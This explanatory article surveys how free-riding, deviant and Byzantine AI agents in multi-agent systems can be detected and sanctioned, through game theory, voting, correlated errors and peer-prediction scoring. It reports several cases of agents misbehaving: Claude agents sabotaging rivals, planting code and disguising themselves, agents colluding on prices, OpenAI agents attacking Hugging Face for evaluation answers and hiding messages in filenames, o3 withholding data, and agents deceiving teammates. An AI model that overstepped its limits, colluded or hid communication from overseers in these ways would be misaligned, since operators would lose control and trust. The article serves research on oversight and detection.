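# Detecting and sanctioning free-riding or deviant agents in multi-agent AI systems

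## What are free-riding and deviance among AI agents?

An AI agent free-rides when it takes a share of a group's joint benefit while contributing little or nothing to it. Free-riding is one kind of deviance, in which an agent departs from the task its operator assigned or from a rule of the group, either intentionally or through a fault. Economists have long studied such behavior in people and firms, and computer scientists have studied it in networks of machines that crash or send false messages. The problem now arises with language models because developers run these models in teams, and agents with different owners have begun to interact in markets and shared software.

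*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a language model plus the software that lets it work in a loop of planning a step, acting through tools, observing the outcome and planning again. A multi-agent system consists of two or more such agents whose actions affect one another. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) likens these teams to computer networks because each agent sees only its local context, several work at once, they exchange messages, and any of them may fail. The possibility of failure makes deviant agents harder to detect, because even an honest agent, meaning one that does its assigned work and reports truthfully, makes mistakes.

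A norm is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that a group's members or whoever runs the group expect every agent to follow. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on an agent for its conduct, such as a fine, less weight in the group's decisions, a worse reputation or removal. Who can impose sanctions depends on who governs the agents. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can sanction any of them. On a platform that several organisations share, each can act only under the common rules, and on the open internet, as Reid and colleagues point out, there is no central authority. They also caution that words like "colluding" describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent or understanding. Similarly, an agent can be a free-rider without having anything like a wish to cheat.

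*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes several agents that build software together and share a reward when a feature ships. The agent that writes the code could use fewer reasoning steps, read less of the context and analyse the problem less thoroughly, and still collect its share if the others' work is enough to ship the feature. Agents could also pass tasks along instead of doing them, or skip the explanations their teammates need.

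### The public goods game

Economists model this with the public goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment e and privately chooses a contribution c to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m and divides it equally, whatever each player put in. Player i earns:

payoff of i = e − c_i + (m / n) × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n)

In a game with four agents, each starts with 20 tokens, and contributions to a shared pot are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each agent ends with 32. If one agent keeps its tokens, the other three put in 60, which grows to 96 and gives each agent 24. The free-rider also has its original 20, so it ends with 44 while the contributors end with 24. If nobody contributes, each agent ends with the 20 it started with.

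Each token put in the pot returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the agent that gave it, so the agent loses 0.6 tokens for each one it gives, whatever the others do. The same conflict between individual and group interest exists whenever m is greater than 1 and smaller than n. A lone free-rider gets 12 more tokens than it would under full cooperation, while the three contributors each get 8 fewer.

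The game also shows why detection is a separate problem. If the agents see only the final pot of 96, they can work out that 20 tokens are missing but not who withheld them, because one agent giving nothing and four agents giving 15 each produce the same pot.

Language models often don't behave like the self-interested players of the theory. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five production models in a related game. Six players with 40 units each could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds, and if the pool missed a target of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with some probability. Four of the five models gave roughly the equal share of 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Telling the models that only their own cash payoff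 mattered reduced these zero-risk contributions for most of them, but neutral wording did not. The models seem to contribute more by default than by calculating their payoffs, and that default can change with the prompt.

It can also lose out to selection. In that game whoever contributes less than a teammate earns more than that teammate, unless failure is certain to wipe out everyone. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents copy higher earners, a population of a single six-agent group drifted towards the model that contributed least, and group success fell. In a population of 30 agents that mixed at random, an exact fair-share model did best at moderate and high risk. An operator who keeps the best-paid agent of each small team may thus be breeding free-riders. (Other researchers have added punishment to the public goods game, and reasoning models often declined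 to join the version that had it.)

### Unwilling or unable

An agent that contributes nothing may be holding back, or it may have tried and failed. A penalty can change how an agent behaves if it is able to do the work, but an agent that can't do the work needs to be helped or replaced.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. Ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information scattered among them. Each agent always has two tasks open, each needing four pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps its own copy. It also gains nothing by withholding one, so there is no dilemma. A simple scripted policy (ask for everything you lack, send whatever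 others ask for, submit at once) completes about 204 tasks.

The eight models, all from 2025, did far worse than the script and differed widely. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 161 tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini 103, and the more capable o3 only 34. Across the eight, general capability did not predict output, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. With requests automated, every agent's needs reach the right holders, and the model only has to answer and submit. With answers automated, every request succeeds, and the model only has to ask and submit. The results, as a percentage of the scripted policy's output:

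| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 both perform poorly without intervention, but for opposite reasons. Flash answers its teammates but is bad at asking and submitting. The o3 agents ask and submit almost perfectly when answers are guaranteed, but their performance collapses when they have to provide the answers themselves. Yadav and colleagues also searched the agents' private reasoning and found language about withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's recorded thoughts, but in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of data "a great bargaining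 chip", although the environment involved no bargaining.

The case for deliberate withholding is strong for o3 but weaker for o3-mini than the table suggests. o3-mini answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated, and almost none of its private thoughts mentioned withholding. When requests were automated, it also left about 40% of its own ready tasks unsubmitted, which would not hurt a teammate. The number of automatic requests may simply have overwhelmed it.

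The remedies' effects support the same conclusion, with a similar exception. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output. But GPT-5-mini, which the decomposition classes as a withholder, gained more from being told the best policy plainly (99%) than from the bonus (75%). Some apparent unwillingness may come from a poor understanding of what "cooperate" requires in practice.

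Identical wrong answers can also arise in different ways. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models a problem along with a simulated consensus of peers who endorsed a wrong answer. With two such peers, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a set of software problems dropped from 1.00 to 0.23. In a condition with the same accuracy, 68% of the reasoning traces were valid, so the model had often derived the right answer and then reported the wrong one. In other failures, it disengaged from the task without adopting the peers' answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing under the same pressure. The peers existed only as text in the prompt, so live teammates might have a different effect.

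An observer also cannot infer misconduct from an agent's goals. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated resource-gathering world with no mention of deception. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals. Monitoring only the agents with competing goals would have missed the deception among aligned agents.

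### Detection as classification

Whatever evidence it uses, a detector can miss a deviant agent or accuse an honest one. Its true positive rate is the share of deviant agents it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of honest agents it wrongly accuses. The chance that an accused agent is actually deviant depends on both rates and on how common deviant agents are.

If 5 of 100 agents are deviant, a detector that catches 90% of deviants and wrongly accuses 5% of honest agents will flag, on average, 4.5 deviants and 4.75 honest agents. More than half of its accusations will be false, even though both of its error rates seem low. If 50 of the 100 agents were deviant, the same detector would flag, on average, 45 deviants and 2.5 honest agents, and about 95% of its accusations would be right.

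Raising the catch rate hardly helps when deviants are rare. A detector that caught all five would still accuse 4.75 honest agents. For nine in ten accusations to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. If errors were independent, an operator could achieve this by requiring two separate flags before acting, and the detector would accuse about 4 deviants and 0.24 honest agents. But errors are unlikely to be independent when the judges are copies of one model, because the copies tend to err together.

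False accusations do harm even when no penalty follows. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran 720 episodes of a cooperative cooking game with four GPT-5.4-mini agents. In most episodes, one player had hidden instructions to misbehave in roughly 30% of its actions while staying cooperative in chat. A "Reneger" promised one thing and did another, a "Misallocator" did useful work that belonged to other players, and a "Disruptor" moved half-finished items to inconvenient tables. Teammates eventually named the culprit in 88% to 97% of episodes. They took longest to notice the Disruptor, by about 30 action steps, because its harm showed only in the progress of the whole kitchen. A teammate named the Disruptor and said what was wrong in the same message in only 31% of its episodes.

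The researchers then told the honest agents to identify who was causing a breakdown, instead of only asking them to point out bottlenecks. This helped in the hardest case, but it cut output by 37.5% in teams with no saboteur. If deviants are as rare as in the example of 100 agents, an operator who makes all agents more suspicious would reduce output in the great majority of teams. This result comes from a real-time game in which talking takes time away from acting, and a team that checks work between turns might lose much less.

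### Experiments with groups of Claude agents

The most varied recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), which covers groups of the company's own Claude models. In one experiment, three copies of a model each had orders to translate the same server software into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, in 120 episodes per model, they discovered one another and fought. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code under another agent's name. One agent running Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's watchdog would leave it alone.

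Each agent in that fight was pursuing the task its operator had assigned, but by deviant means, and no single agent was the only deviant one. The disguises also make detection harder, because a log may attribute a harmful process to the wrong agent. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

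In two further experiments, agents competed for something they shared. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other means of coordination. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. This is collusion, in which some agents coordinate towards their own aim against the aim of the whole system. A detector that looks for an agent out of line with its peers would not flag any of them.

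The trust experiments are closest to the detection problem. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions per episode about a world it could not see, relying on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. Because of the overlap, the liar eventually contradicted two other scouts, so a careful listener could identify it. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 held near 0.85.

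In a companion experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and individual members held the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic acknowledges that making agents more suspicious of outliers helps in the scout experiment, where the outlying report was a lie, but hurts here, where the outlying information was true.

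These settings were staged, some of them to provoke conflict, and every agent was a Claude, but there have also been real incidents. Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used filenames inside a piece of internal software as a secret message board, and they set it up again after OpenAI cleared it without noticing what it was. In its reasoning, one agent cited its peers' conduct as a reason to continue, which illustrates how cheating can spread. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those evaluations, so the case is poor evidence about what monitoring would have caught.

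Anderson also thinks training could lead to free-riding in the future. If developers reward each agent in a team for how much it appears to have contributed, an agent can earn more reward by claiming others' work, or by obscuring its own so that teammates cannot claim it. This is a forecast about training methods that laboratories may adopt, and no measured case supports it yet.

### Three situations

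The available responses to free-riding and deviance depend mainly on whether the agents do the same work and whether most of them are honest.

When agents do the same work and most of them are honest, their outputs can be compared, so each agent provides a check on the others, as with the four scouts. An agent that keeps contradicting the rest becomes a suspect, even if nobody knows the right answer in advance. However, the majority is trustworthy only if the honest agents' errors are independent enough. In one of Anthropic's projects, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Agents this similar may well make the same mistakes.

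When agents do the same work and most of them deviate, comparing them with one another makes the honest ones look deviant. Suppose three of the four agents in the public goods game keep their tokens and one contributes all 20. The pot grows to 32 and pays 8 to each, so the free-riders end with 28 and the contributor with 8. A rule that penalises whoever departs from the majority would then fine the only contributor. Such a majority can form without any agreement among the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-choice game in which each player gains by betraying the other, Anthropic's agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment. When most agents deviate, the group needs a trusted check, meaning evidence of correctness that the judged agents cannot control, such as a human audit, a question with a known answer or a program that verifies proofs.

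When agents do different work, an observer can't compare them with one another to find the deviant, even if almost all of them are honest. In the software team, one agent plans, one writes code, one tests and one documents. A thin test report may be due to a lazy tester or clean code, and any of the four may be at fault for a late feature. The observer sees a joint result and has to infer each agent's part in it. The kitchen experiment also gave each player a separate role, and teammates were slowest to notice the saboteur whose damage appeared only in the flow of the whole kitchen.

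## How can a deviant be found when several agents do the same work?

When several agents do the same task, an operator can compare their answers and look for the one that disagrees with the rest. Suppose five agents count the errors in one document and report 41, 42, 40, 43 and 90. The operator can measure how far each report is from the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted. The median here is 42, so four reports are off by at most 2 and the fifth is off by 48. The median would still be 42 if the last agent had reported 1,000. The mean is a worse reference point because the last report raises it to 51.2, which makes every honest agent appear to be off by 8 or more. The operator then decides how large a distance is acceptable, and either discards the reports beyond it or gives them less weight.

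A single answer that differs from the others is weak evidence of deviance, because honest agents make mistakes. If an honest agent's answer differs on 20% of tasks and a deviant's on 60%, flagging agents after one task would catch 60% of deviants and accuse 20% of honest agents. Waiting for 20 tasks and flagging any agent whose answer differed on at least nine would catch 94% of deviants and accuse 1% of honest agents, provided each agent's mistakes on different tasks are independent. The operator should also collect every answer before any agent sees another's. Shehata and Li's models often gave up a right answer after reading that their peers preferred a wrong one, and agents that copy each other no longer provide a check.

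This method detects difference from the group, not lack of effort, so a free-rider that guesses the usual answer will rarely stand out. Federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model by sending a server updates instead of their data, had a version of this problem before language-model agents did. A device could send back the model it had just received with a little noise added, and get the finished model without training anything. Servers could compare updates to find such devices, but an honest device with unusual data might look just as odd.

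### How many honest agents are needed

Computer scientists use the term Byzantine agent for a participant that may behave in any way, including telling different partners different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals must agree by messenger whether to attack a city, but some of them are traitors. If the messages are unsigned, a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee agreement.

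The argument starts with one commander and two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey whatever order he received. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, so three generals cannot cope with one traitor. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, each of three generals could simulate f of them, and the three could then cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

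Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received, then follows the majority of the three values he has. But this doesn't always reveal the traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 2, but "retreat" from Lieutenant 3. Either Lieutenant 3 misreported his order or the commander sent him a different one. Lieutenant 1 is right to attack in both cases, but he can't tell which of the two is the traitor. A group can therefore agree despite a deviant and still not know which member to sanction.

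Signatures help with both problems. Lamport and colleagues showed that if nobody can forge a signature, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. A commander who signs two contradictory orders leaves proof that any general can show to the others. But signatures don't expose an agent that tells everyone the same lie.

The threshold is lower when a trusted collector counts the votes. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) describes systems that run several copies of a program on separate processors and accept the output that most copies produce. With 2f + 1 copies, f can be Byzantine and the f + 1 correct outputs still form a majority. Fewer copies are enough because each sends its output to one place, so a faulty copy can't send different outputs to different voters. To withstand two Byzantine members, a group needs seven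 members if they must agree among themselves by unsigned messages, but only five if a trusted program counts the votes. The copies must also all receive the same requests, and if they pass these to one another instead of getting them from a trusted source, they face the generals' problem again. An organisation that runs all its own agents can easily provide a trusted collector, but agents that meet on an open network may not have one.

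Schneider's result also requires the copies to fail independently and to be deterministic, meaning that the same requests always produce the same output. Language-model agents usually meet neither condition.

### Comparing answers that do not match

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two honest runs on the same task can reach different conclusions, or phrase the same conclusion differently. A vote that looks for identical text could therefore find no majority even when the runs agree. This is easy to fix for short answers, because a program can extract the final number or the letter of the chosen option and compare only that.

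For longer answers, an operator can compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the meanings diverge. The suspect is the answer with the lowest average similarity to the others. This method is imprecise, though. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured semantic distance, which is 1 minus this similarity, between 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. The averages for all 703 pairs of models fell between 0.16 and 0.39, so most answers looked alike. A deviant that changes one figure in a long report would barely change the report's vector.

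Another approach is to have agents score each other's answers, which turns text into numbers that a program can average. If each evaluator gives several scores, for accuracy and logic for example, the scores form a vector, and the operator needs a median for vectors. The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' vectors A₁ … Aₙ:

geometric median = the z that minimises ‖z − A₁‖ + ‖z − A₂‖ + … + ‖z − Aₙ‖

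*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system called DecentLLMs, in which worker agents answer a question without communicating. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts, and broadcast their scores. Each evaluator computes the geometric median of each answer's scores, and the system selects the answer with the highest result. The system also records all the scores, so an operator could later remove workers that received low scores or evaluators that scored unfairly.

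DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two simulated systems in which agents vote on one leader's proposal. This setup favors DecentLLMs, because Jo and Park assumed that the leader always proposed roughly the worst answer that could still pass the vote.

Jo and Park's test with dishonest evaluators is more informative. Eight honest evaluators scored nine honest workers and one Byzantine worker, whose answers contained advertisements and altered numbers. Jo and Park then added evaluators that gave the Byzantine worker full marks and everyone else zero. The system chose an honest worker's answer with up to six of these colluding evaluators but failed with seven, even though eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest. The colluders' scores are identical while the honest evaluators' scores differ slightly, so seven colluders can outweigh eight honest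 evaluators.

On the honest scores that Jo and Park published for this example, the geometric median withstands one more colluder than a plain average, which would have held with five and failed with six. The gain is small because no evaluator can give more than 100 points in total. Without such a cap, a single liar could shift an average by any amount.

The honest evaluators were a bigger weakness. They gave one wrong answer a combined score of 83.0 and a correct one only 55.6, so a sanction based on these scores would have penalized the agent that answered correctly.

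### Letting each agent judge its neighbours

DecentLLMs needs every evaluator to see every answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Anchored Consensus, a method for networks in which each agent hears only from its neighbours. Every agent answers the question and scores its own answer. It then scores its neighbours' answers and discards up to F of those that score lower than its own, starting from the worst. F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that the designer expects any agent to have. The agent then revises its answer using those it kept, and the cycle repeats for several rounds.

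This works only if the network has enough links. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Every agent then has at least one neighbour left after discarding F of them, and the network does not split into groups that settle on different answers.

Lee and colleagues compared Self-Anchored Consensus with an earlier method that weights each answer by the confidence the agent reports. A Byzantine agent can defeat the earlier method by always claiming full confidence. In one test, four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries worked on competition mathematics problems. A majority of the honest agents ended up with the right answer on 10% of the problems with self-reported confidence, and on 93.3% with Self-Anchored Consensus.

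But all four honest agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages, so a majority vote on the seven agents' first answers would have scored 100%. Discussion lowered accuracy even under the better method, and with seven agents and six rounds it took 91 model calls per problem instead of seven. Discussion was more useful when the honest agents differed in skill. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, weaker honest agents improved from 43% to 60% in one network, and stronger ones from 68% to 71%.

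The tests used only one kind of attack, in which adversaries repeated a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence. The new method ignores claimed confidence, so this attack was easy to resist. An adversary that writes persuasive wrong answers would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an honest agent that is confidently wrong can also discard its correct neighbours and stay wrong.

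### Deviance in conduct

A deviant can also do harm without giving an answer that stands out. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents tried to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any outcome. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

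Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Across both models, groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Suspicion did harm here too, as it did in the kitchen experiment. When the instructions warned Qwen3-14B that Byzantine agents might be present, although there were none, its success rate was 59.1%, compared with 75.4% without the warning.

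Berdoz and colleagues then grouped eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four Byzantine ones, running 25 trials for each number of Byzantine agents. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. Most of the failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on an invalid number.

The classical threshold requires at least 4, 7 and 10 agents for one, two and three Byzantine members, and the groups met it with 9, 10 and 11. The group with four Byzantine members had 12 agents, one too few. The Byzantine agents could not even send different messages to different partners. Meeting the threshold guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but these agents had to improvise one in conversation. Both models are small, and stronger ones may do better. Still, an operator with a trusted collector has little reason to let agents negotiate a result that a few lines of ordinary code could compute.

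An operator has to compare how agents behave over time to catch one that stalls. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) does this with simulated traffic lights, where each agent controls one junction and shares information with its neighbours. The agents do the same kind of work under different local conditions. The method sorts the agents' observations into eight typical situations, then maps how each agent moves from one combination of situation and action to the next. It adds statistics about how each agent communicates. The Isolation Forest algorithm then repeatedly splits the agents into groups at random, and ranks an agent as more suspicious the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest.

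Murimi measured the rankings by the chance that a randomly chosen deviant ranks above a randomly chosen honest agent, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When attackers controlled ten of 100 junctions and all forced the same light phase, that chance was 0.982. When set to flag ten agents, the detector caught about eight of the ten attackers and wrongly flagged about two honest agents.

That was one of the best cases. The average over four kinds of attack and three proportions of attackers was 0.727 with 100 junctions and 0.581 with 25. The detector did well against agents whose behaviour became rigid, but barely better than guessing against agents with corrupted sensor readings. A simple check for unusual readings did somewhat better on those. Murimi also gave the detector the true share of attackers, which an operator would not normally know. Cutting flagged agents out of the communication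 network did not reliably improve traffic, and in one condition it made traffic significantly worse.

### Shared errors

Every form of comparison relies on honest agents making different mistakes. Suppose five agents each err on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong on 5.8% of questions. If they share every error, the majority will be wrong on 20%, the same as a single agent.

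Real groups fall somewhere in between. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula. If n agents each err with probability p, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the share of wrong votes varies from question to question with variance:

variance = p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent agents would have a variance of p(1 − p) / n. The group is therefore as steady as a smaller group of independent agents, of size:

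effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent voters never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Adding voters doesn't necessarily make the majority right, either. *Odds Law* proves that, as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose every agent has an 80% chance of being wrong on the same fifth of questions and a 5% chance on the rest. Each agent is then wrong on 20% of questions overall, and the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.56. The majority of five such agents would be wrong on 19% of questions, and the majority of a million would be wrong on 20%.

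A correlation that high is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the errors of language models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The table shows how three panels did on the same 400 pairs.

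| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective size | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models beat the more diverse panels here, so independence did not make up for lower accuracy. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the frontier models lost most of their advantage and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

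*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that shared errors will not disappear as models improve.

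Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Smarter ways of combining the votes, even with access to the correct answers, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to shared errors.

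Choosing models from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard. To better predict which models fail together, Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of answers, since two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. After correction for chance, the pairs of models furthest apart by this measure shared about half as many wrong answers as the closest pairs. The link was modest but consistent across ten benchmarks, whereas differences in meaning between answers predicted almost nothing about shared errors. An operator could use the compression measure to choose a more varied panel, but still couldn't treat the panel's errors as independent.

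### When the outlier is right

Shared errors can make an honest agent look deviant. Suppose four copies of one model work beside a fifth agent that runs a different model. Each model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the copies make the same errors, and the two models err independently. The fifth agent disagrees with the others on 32% of questions, and it is right in half of those cases. The copies always form the majority, so only the fifth agent ever disagrees with it. A longer record makes this worse, because the fifth agent's disagreements accumulate even though it is as reliable as the others.

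*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how often this could happen. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model was right. An operator who penalized every departure from the majority would have penalized the right models on those questions.

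When a question has many possible wrong answers, as in a long calculation, mistakes tend to scatter. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. If four of ten agents agree on a figure and the other six give six different figures, the four are probably right. An operator can use this by asking for a worked result instead of a choice between a few options. Matching wrong answers are also more informative on such questions, because two agents that arrive at the same wrong figure to four decimal places have probably copied, colluded or inherited the same flaw.

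An agent that disagrees with the others is therefore worth investigating, but disagreement alone is a poor reason to punish it. The operator can read the reasoning behind the odd answer, or test the agents on a small set of questions with known answers to learn which are reliable and which errors they share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a set before relying on a panel's agreement. Without some check, penalizing dissent teaches a well-informed agent to give the popular answer, even when it is the only agent that could have corrected the group.

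## Can scoring make honest work pay when nobody knows the right answer?

An operator who cannot check answers can still reward agents by comparing their reports. The simplest scheme is output agreement, which gives an agent a point whenever its report matches a peer's report on the same item. Suppose two agents review items of which 80% are fine and 20% are faulty. If both examine every item and never err, they always agree, and each earns 1 point per item. They would earn the same by reporting "fine" every time without looking, and since looking takes effort, they do better by not looking.

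Agents that look but make mistakes do even worse compared with idle agents. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of items, so both would score higher if they both said "fine" every time without looking. An agent that stopped looking alone would score lower, because it would match its honest peer on only 74% of items. An agent therefore does better by working if its peer works, provided it values the saved effort at less than 0.08 points, and by idling if its peer idles. Both working and both idling are equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

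Output agreement can also penalize an agent for reporting what it found. If both agents are right only 70% of the time, an agent that finds a fault should expect a 45% chance that its peer will report one too, so it would do better to say "fine". The scheme rewards honest reports only if an agent's own finding is always its peer's most likely report, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls the self-dominating assumption.

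The same weakness affects language models. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier method in which one model writes answers, another judges them, and both are rewarded when they agree. A judge that recognises a wrong answer can earn a higher reward by approving it.

### Subtracting agreement by chance

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy that uses several items. It rewards an agent for matching its peer on the same item, and subtracts a point when the agent's report matches the peer's report on a different item:

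score = (match on the same item) − (match on different items)

Suppose 80% of items have one right answer and 20% have the other, and agents are scored on how often they match on the same item minus how often they match on different items. Agents that answer without looking at the items match equally often in both cases, so their expected score is 0. Two perfectly accurate agents always match on the same item and match on different items with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so each has an expected score of 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

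| What both agents do | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "fine" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Say "fine" at random, 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Look, and are right 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Look, and are always right | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The subtraction also makes honesty the better choice for an agent that is right 70% of the time and finds a fault. Its peer reports faults on 38% of all items, but on 45% of the items where the agent found one. Reporting the fault therefore earns about 0.07 on average, and saying "fine" loses about 0.07. An honest answer can earn a positive score even if it is rare, because the score depends on whether the peer gives that answer more often than it usually does.

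Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, proved that an agent whose reports don't depend on the items has an expected score of 0, whatever its peer does. The result holds with as few as two agents and three items, but the items must be statistically alike, and the agents must not know which of their reports the operator will compare. The agents also need some items in common, so if they all do different work, the operator has to create overlap, for instance by giving some tasks to two agents at random.

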